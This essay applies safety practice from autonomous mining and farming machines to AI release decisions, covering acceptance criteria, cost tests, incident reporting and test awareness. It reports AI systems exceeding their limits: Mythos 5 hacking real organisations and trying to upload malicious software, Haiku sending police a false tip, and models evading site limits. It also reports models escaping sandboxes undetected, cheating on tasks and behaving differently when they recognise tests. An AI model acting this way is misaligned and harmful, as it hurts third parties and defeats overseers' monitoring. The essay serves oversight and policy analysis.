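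The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included a test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would exploit the weakness. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 39% for the June model, Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it doesn't explain the rating, because in June Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low", one step better than its later rating for Mythos 5.2. (The summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the developer's report on its tests, first gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it on 25 June.) Anthropic raised the rating to "low" when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

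The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found the most serious evidence. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In a separate review of such incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Anthropic gave METR access to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

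Raising the rating was the right response to this evidence, but it also means that "very low" had been too confident, or at least that the tests behind it had missed something important. The same caution applies to a sandbox score from November. Anthropic has to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work and whether its monitoring would catch the remaining 3.1%. It must also consider that the model often suspects it is being tested.

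Developers draw some reassurance from comparing a new model with earlier ones. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 matched or beat the company's recent models on most alignment measures. Matching the previous model is an even weaker criterion than requiring an autonomous truck to match human drivers, because human drivers have a long accident record and Mythos 5.1 had been on sale for about two months.

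Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, tentatively agrees that the risk is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes the process as gathering a great deal of data and then going by "vibes", though he says this usually produces good decisions. His agreement is a useful check on the reasoning, but he relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic chose to publish.

### What score would have been too high?

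Mowshowitz's criticism is easier to assess in biology, where the results are more concrete. Anthropic asked teams to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one about phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the phage group, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found errors of judgement throughout the model's work.

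Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, the exercise is informative but isn't an acceptance test. Anthropic could have said beforehand that, for example, two reports scoring 6 or more would trigger stronger safeguards. That cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but much harder for the company to explain away.

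The threshold for AI research is numerical, and it has caused more disagreement. Anthropic clarified in April that a model crosses it if AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR estimated in the autumn that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and that any acceleration was in line with current trends.

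An estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 can't show that the true figure is below 2. It may also measure the wrong thing, since faster research doesn't necessarily make models improve at the same rate. Anthropic had revised this threshold again before the August report. A revision can be justified if the old wording tracked the danger badly. But when models are already close to the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new version is better or just more convenient. The company should therefore publish the result under both the old and new thresholds.

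A model can also do harm before release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer can use such a model on its own code for months without selling it. Anthropic therefore reviews models separately before using them internally, much as a mine tests a truck on site before letting it haul.

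### What Europe and California require

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring an acceptance criterion. The Code is voluntary, but signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must define in advance how it will decide whether each major risk is acceptable, normally using tiers of measurable capability, and must leave a safety margin. It must apply these criteria before release and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.

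The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code requires a criterion but lets the developer propose how much risk that criterion allows.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how probable such an incident can be. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

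The law mainly turns a company's voluntary promises into obligations. That gives developers a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for both SB 53 and the European rules, much as industry helped write Western Australia's mining code. Companies can follow the resulting rules, but the rules, like the frameworks, leave open how much risk is acceptable.

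### Nineteen days off the market

The American government has no published procedure for approving AI models, yet in June 2026 it took two of them off the market. That month an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports these events and concludes that they amount to a licensing system in practice.

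This is the strongest outside check on any release described here, since a chief inspector of mines could not have acted much faster. It is also the hardest to plan for. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An AI developer that wants to avoid another withdrawal has to guess what the framework requires, whereas a mine in British Columbia knows what its plan must contain before the chief inspector will confirm it. The public also can't tell whether the government removed a danger or only delayed a product.

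### Amodei's plan and the capture objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

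The waiting period applies to internal use, which a rule about release would not cover. It would give evaluators time to find problems before the model's work became part of its successor. It would constrain developers at the current pace of releases, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. But it would apply only if a model counted as "much stronger", and Anthropic's dispute with Mowshowitz shows how much people can disagree about whether a model does.

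According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because a large developer can accommodate resident evaluators and wait three months more easily than a start-up can, and it employs many of the people who know how to write the tests. Investors in driverless tractors made a similar complaint about permits in California.

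Sacks's objection is weaker against rules that cover only the strongest models, because most start-ups would be exempt and the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Amodei's interest in the outcome is also not evidence that the tests would be useless. Sacks has a good case if the developers choose the evaluators and draft the thresholds, but a much weaker one if a public body does both, pays the evaluators itself, and can refuse Anthropic's next model as readily as anyone else's.

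## What could AI release decisions borrow?

An AI developer could adopt many of the machine industry's practices without waiting for a new law. Two early proposals, *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, borrowed the idea of safety cases from industries such as nuclear power. Clymer and colleagues listed sixteen kinds of argument that a developer could use, but gave none of them full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models.

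Developers have since taken up part of the idea. Google DeepMind's framework calls for safety cases, and in October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage the organisations using them, along with an internal review and a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic now issues such reports regularly.

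Some safety engineers think that AI developers have copied the safety case without most of the work behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft engine is safe because its designers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, with testing as one step among many. AI developers tend to start the safety case when the model is finished. Some safety cases also skip steps in the reasoning. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

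In 2025, Habli and other colleagues had already proposed a broader approach, the "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded), which covers the whole system in its setting, including ethical questions such as fairness. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Six practices from mines and farms would help developers do that.

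### Permitted conditions that software enforces

A mine sets the area where its driverless machines may work and stops them at the edge. At Wilpinjong, the control system stopped any dozer that started to leave its zone. A second boundary, farther out, only set off an alarm when a vehicle crossed it.

AI developers often rely on instructions, which are weaker than either boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected real web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, and the model sent Philadelphia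 police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The stated conditions are sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

A developer could list the tools, websites, spending and running time that each release permits, and state which limits are enforced by software and which exist only as instructions. During tests, a network filter could let the model read any page but stop it from submitting forms except on dummy sites. This filter would probably have stopped the false tip, even if nobody had thought about police websites.

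Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It can miss attempts, just as a tractor's person detector can miss people, so a developer should also have a fixed network rule that doesn't depend on the classifier.

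People buy general-purpose models partly for uses the developer never listed, so a list of permitted subjects would either cover almost everything or make the model much less useful. Limits on actions avoid most of this problem. For example, a travel agent's AI model needs to submit forms and make payments, but it needs to do so only on websites its user has approved and up to an amount the user has set.

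Even an enforced limit protects only against the dangers it covers. The excavator at Wilpinjong stayed inside both boundaries throughout the shift, so neither could have prevented the collision.

### A pass mark set in advance

A mine can choose a truck's stopping distance before the truck arrives, and Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each release review. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Developers have mostly defined these thresholds by what a model can do.

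Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, since it is unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk low enough. American aviation regulators, for example, allow failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely no more than once in a billion flight hours. A developer would use the risk limit to choose a capability threshold, then rely mainly on that threshold because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

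An example with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Fifty people a year try to use it for one, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. The model reaches the limit when it raises the chance of success for each person who gets past the safeguards by:

(1/10,000) / (50 × 0.01) = 2 in 10,000

Without safeguards, the most risk the model could add per person would be 2 in a million. The developer would ask biologists what test result corresponds to that much help, write down their answer, and only then test the model.

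All these inputs are hard to estimate. If 500 people tried instead of 50, the permitted increase would fall by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them on their own.

Even a rough limit, set in advance, would be better than a rating of "low", because outsiders can dispute the 50 or the 99%. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, a task that involves weighing benefits against harms to society.

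Developers will sometimes discover during testing that a criterion is poor. They should be free to tighten it immediately, but should wait until the next model to loosen it.

### The safeguards a developer turned down

Under the British rule, a company that leaves out a precaution may have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so it helps to record which precautions the company considered and why it rejected them. For example, investigators could see from Wilpinjong's risk assessment that the mine had rejected collision avoidance.

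AI developers generally publish much more about the safeguards they added than about those they rejected. Feakins and colleagues recommend two tools from safety engineering. A hazard log tracks each hazard and what people have done about it, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

In their example, a developer cannot remove everything relevant to weapons from its training data, so it trains the model on people's ratings of its answers to make harmful answers less likely. It then adds more safety training because this method is imperfect. Training on ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that.

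The British cost test would make such decisions easier to check. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. It prevents an expected $5 million of damage a year, so it costs four times its benefit. The developer could leave it out if the disproportion factor were 3 but would have to add it if the factor were 10, so someone other than the developer should choose the factor.

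This method has a problem if a model might cause human extinction. If the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth any cost, so a developer could never justify rejecting a safeguard. The ALARP principle, which Feakins and colleagues suggest eases this problem, can't do so on its own because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A better approach, from HSE's framework, is to set an upper limit on the probability first. Below that limit, the developer would treat a catastrophe as a very large but finite loss and use the cost test to compare safeguards.

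A public list of rejected safeguards could also help attackers. Anthropic already faces this problem with its risk reports. For an earlier report, it planned to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. It could do the same with the list.

### A residual-risk statement for the customer

Mine operators who know how far a truck's sensors can detect a vehicle in dust can set a suitable speed limit. For a business using an AI model, the nearest equivalent to this information is the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safeguards, its behaviour when working autonomously, its tendency to cheat on tests, its potential for misuse in making weapons and its possible welfare.

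That range of topics suits someone judging whether Anthropic should have released the model. A business that wants the model to fill in web forms has narrower questions. It needs to know how often the model submits a form it shouldn't, in what circumstances, and what would prevent it.

If a developer reported that its model submitted a form without permission in 6 of 1,000 test tasks, a business running 500 similar tasks a day should expect about three such submissions a day. The business could then decide whether to have a person approve each form before the model submits it, much as a mine operator decides whether to keep water carts off the road.

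These statements have to describe the tests precisely. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Mythos Preview model three days after the document's date, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A customer who missed this might trust the monitoring too much. The document has a dated list of changes at the front, which is a good way to correct such errors.

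Customers also need to know when a safeguard changes the product they use. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after a backlash over a "silent downgrade" in Fable 5, and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A developer could abuse a residual-risk statement by warning customers about a problem it should have fixed. ISO's three-step method guards against this by putting warnings and other user information last, after design changes and protective devices. The list of rejected safeguards would let a reviewer check that the developer had followed the same order. A warning isn't enough if the developer could easily have blocked the unwanted forms.

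### Which version passed?

When version 8 arrived at the hypothetical Swedish mine, the tests of the person detector had to be repeated, but not those of the brakes themselves. AI developers already tie their main risk assessments to particular models. Anthropic (2025), for example, limited its pilot report to its frontier models from summer 2025 and to harm caused largely by the models' own actions.

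Besides the model, an AI product includes standing instructions, filters and tools, and the developer can change any of these without changing the model. A release record could identify the exact version of each part, and every test result could refer to that record. The developer could then decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
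| Newly trained model | All of them |
| A filter that blocks fewer requests | Misuse tests, including whether dangerous requests now get through |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Tests of autonomous work with that tool |
| New standing instructions | A sample from every group of tests |
| An urgent filter that blocks more requests | A quick check, with full tests afterwards |

Passing the right tests is not enough if someone then installs the wrong filter. Bloomfield and colleagues cover this in a template for changes, which requires the developer to show that the change is adequate, that its staff have made and deployed it correctly, and that its systems for making changes are adequate too.

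In 2024, Buhl and colleagues' questions for further research included when and how to update a safety case after release. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole life of a system, from the first design decisions until the developer retires it. The developer might then respond to a problem found in use by changing how it trains the next model, as well as by adjusting a filter.

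Developers change their products often, but they can automate many of their tests, so repeating them should take much less time than 30,000 mannequin trials. Urgent safety fixes need not wait long for review. Under the last row of the table, a stricter filter can go live after a quick check, while a looser one has to wait. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so the whole product also needs a full review at regular intervals. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which would be a reasonable schedule.

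### Seventy-two days to notice

After the Wilpinjong collision, the NSW Resources Regulator formed an investigation team with the mine's owner and worker representatives. The team sought to find the causes and did not gather evidence for a prosecution. The regulator issued a first notice to other mines four weeks after the accident and published the full report about three months later.

AI incidents have no comparable routine, but the public record of them is growing. The UK AI Security Institute published its own report on the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and that it has since stopped doing so. Anthropic (2026) also summarised cases of people misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models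 Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, but its summary is AI-generated and cannot replace an investigation.

Anthropic's October report grouped its models' unintended actions into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
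- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Haiku sent the false murder tip on 18 July. The police website flagged it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before publishing its report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

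Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a reporting deadline that started on discovery would have saved a few days at most. A daily check of every form its models submitted to outside websites might have saved more than two months.

A company can miss an incident even when it is looking for one. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only after it began assembling transcripts for METR, an outside investigator, and noticed a set that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

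Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, adds that the suspension will last until the company is confident it can monitor its agents.

That confidence needs an acceptance criterion too. Anthropic could plant 300 forbidden actions in realistic tests and restore access only if the monitoring blocked all of them. By the rule of three, that result would support a claim that the monitoring misses fewer than 1% of actions of the kinds tested. A developer should also name in advance who can halt a model's use and who must approve restarting it. If these are different people, the team that wants its tests running again can't make the decision alone.

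Publishing incidents can penalise the companies that look hardest for them. Anthropic drew national news coverage and a police rebuke for a tip that had gone to spam, and a less open company might have kept quiet. The approach in New South Wales, where the regulator checked for serious breaches of the law before investigating causes, would reduce this problem. A public body could offer AI developers similar treatment for incidents they report promptly, and reserve prosecution for serious breaches and cover-ups.

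## Where does the comparison break down?

A mine's safety team could list on one page most of the ways a driverless haul truck might kill someone. The truck could hit a person or a vehicle, slide off a ramp, or start up beside a fitter. The mine also knows its own roads and controls who enters the site. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no such short list of hazards and no comparable control over where the model is used or who is exposed to it. The same model may draft a lease for one user while editing payment software for another, and the developer cannot foresee most of what people will do with it.

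For some products this is only a difference of degree. Driverless tractors already work in fields that anyone can enter. If a developer sells a model only for booking travel, and software limits which websites it can reach and how much it can spend, the hazards may again fit on a page or two. For a model on open sale, the difference is one of kind, because a safety case that addresses hazards one at a time depends on a nearly complete list, and nobody can tell how much of that list is missing.

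An engineer can name most of a truck's dangerous actions in advance, such as failing to brake. But when an AI model works on a long task, there are also hazards that can't be seen in any single action. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then rebuilt its monitoring to judge where a whole sequence of actions was heading, as well as whether each action was allowed.

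### When stopping does harm

A truck in trouble can usually stop. The nearest equivalents for a model are refusing a request and shutting down, but neither is always safe. Refusing is safe when somebody wants help making a nerve agent, but much less so when a company wants help finding how intruders are getting into its network. An AI agent that shuts down halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave staff with two incomplete copies.

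This is a difference of degree, because an abrupt stop is dangerous for some machines too, such as a forwarder with a log in its grapple. Engineers deal with this by designing a safe state for each task. An AI developer could do the same by requiring an agent to finish or undo its current step before it stops, but only for tasks the developer knows about.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. A truck manufacturer that discovers a fault knows which mines have the truck and can correct it there. A developer that discovers a fault in published weights can release a better version, but people who like the fault will keep the old one. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore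 give little credit to any safeguard that users can remove, and should not count on a recall at all.

### Customers who want the safeguards to fail

People who attack autonomous machines, for example by jamming a forwarder's radio, are usually outsiders, and hardly anyone buys a haul truck to hurt people. An AI developer's attacker may be a paying customer, and the harm comes from the model doing what that customer asked.

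The UK AI Security Institute found that people could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025. But the safeguards were improving. The institute's testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, roughly 40 times as long as the minutes they needed for the previous generation of models.

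The institute measured effort in hours, which nobody can convert into failures per million requests. Suppose one odd wording in 10 million gets past a filter. A developer that tests wordings at random will probably never find it, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it in a day. It will then work every time, for everyone the attacker sends it to. The rule of three is no use here because it assumes that nobody picks the trials to make the system fail.

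Deliberate attack is a different kind of problem for a truck engineer, but other industries have long dealt with it. Safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools. An AI developer could set a similar acceptance criterion, such as two outside teams each spending 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

### 360,000 failures a week

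A jailbreak that works for one user of a model will usually work for all of them, unlike a safe break-in, which opens only that safe. Truck failures are also mostly local. Every truck running the same software may have the same blind spot for crouching people, but it only matters when someone crouches in front of a truck, and the mine can park the whole fleet after the first accident. A flaw in a popular model can reach hundreds of millions of people within a week of an update.

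Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI's figures from September 2026 put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news article. If each of them made one comparable request a week, the test result would allow up to:

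1.2 billion × 3/10,000 = 360,000 failures a week

The same result would look quite good at a mine. In the next table, each of 100 trucks works 6,000 hours a year and has a person in its path once every 100 hours, which makes 6,000 encounters a year across the fleet.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Missed people a year, 100 trucks | Failures a week, 1.2 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
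| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 0.018 | 3,600 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.000005 | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true number of failures could be far lower, or zero. Most chatbot failures also do much less damage than a haul truck failure. But if one failure in 10,000 led to a serious injury, 360,000 failures a week would still cause 36 serious injuries.

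The difference is one of degree, but it is very large, and a gradual release reduces it only in proportion to the share of users who receive it. If the developer began with 1% of its users, the limit would still be 3,600 failures a week.

### Why test prompts differ from real ones

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons why trials often don't: test prompts may be too narrow to cover what people do, developers deliberately choose difficult or hostile prompts, and models can often recognise the prompts as tests.

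Difficult prompts help find weaknesses, just as testing a mining machine with a mannequin in dust reveals more than testing it with one in sunshine. But the failure rate on difficult prompts doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, and the two may not even move in the same direction from one model to the next. Use also changes after release. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

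Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of containing one, while 1.2 billion conversations would contain about 120.

Mine operators have the same problem with wet roads and empty roads, so the difference is one of degree. They can count wet days, but developers have no settled way to count the kinds of requests people make.

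### A product that recognises the test

A language model differs in kind from a machine like a haul truck because it can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to. A haul truck brakes the same way on the test area as in the pit. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had written software to recognise the tests.

GPT-5.2 can easily recognize traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave records of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

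UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports newer findings. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result. But the other 4% of runs are too few to show how it behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility.

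Research is mixed on how models behave when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

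In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

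Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model more dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

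Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real ones, it will cheat in about 8% of test runs and 33% of real ones.

Rate in tests: 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8%

Rate in use: 0.05 × 7% + 0.95 × 34% = 33%

The inputs come from different models and measure different things, so the fourfold gap is only an illustration. With models like those Hsu and Arnesen studied, the tests would make the model look worse than it is. More trials wouldn't help in either case, because every extra run would have the same bias.

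Developers could measure the bias by running matched tests with and without the clues. Anthropic has done part of this work by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good score.

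Developers also need to state which kind of awareness they have measured, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from a study of 37 open models. In the OpenAI data, tests for scheming were recognisable almost every time, but GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in only 27% of them. Counting only the mentions would badly underestimate the problem.

Until developers measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, good and bad test results deserve different weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is much weaker evidence. One outside evaluator went further and declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested, according to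 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

When tests before release are weak, a mine can start with a few autonomous trucks and watch them closely. AI models are getting harder to watch. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This version had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

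### ALARP without a probability

ALARP's cost test requires an estimate of the risk. A threefold error in that estimate was tolerable for the truck's second sensor, but the error could be far larger for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million a year and would halve the chance that a model causes a disaster killing a million people. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, the disaster would cost about £2.3 trillion.

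| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm prevented a year | Spending required at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £1.1 billion | £11.3 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | £11.3 million | £113 million |
| 1 in 10 million | £113,000 | £1.1 million |

The developer must add the safeguard in the first two rows and may leave it out in the third. No accident record or test can yet establish which row is right, and sensitivity analysis only confirms that the decision depends on a number nobody knows.

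The burden of proof helps somewhat, because a developer that doesn't know the probability can't show that a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate, and so should add the £100 million safeguard. But by the same reasoning it would then have to add the next one, at £1 billion, and eventually not release the model at all. Keeping the model off the market can also do harm, for example if companies would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The burden of proof therefore determines who has to produce the evidence, but not how much is enough.

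An upper limit on the risk has the same problem, because a developer can't show by testing that its model is below HSE's limit for industrial disasters, 1 in 5,000 a year. A government could treat every model as over the limit unless its developer can show otherwise. That policy would be coherent and would probably stop most frontier releases, but it would be a political choice about uncertainty that engineers could not make for the government.

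Instead of absolute risk, many developers assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, such as human performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise undetected. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, each increase might seem small enough to accept, but after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times what it was at the start. A mine that compares its autonomous trucks with human drivers has a roughly stable baseline.

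ALARP also does little for people who bear the risk and get nothing in return. The water cart's driver earns a wage and has a right to be consulted. A farmer in a country where nobody uses the model has neither, but would share the risk of a pandemic that somebody used the model to create. A developer following ALARP would count the farmer's death at full value, then weigh it against its own costs without asking the farmer.

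HSE's limits on individual risk don't fill this gap. Applied to 8 billion people, its limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would allow 8,000.

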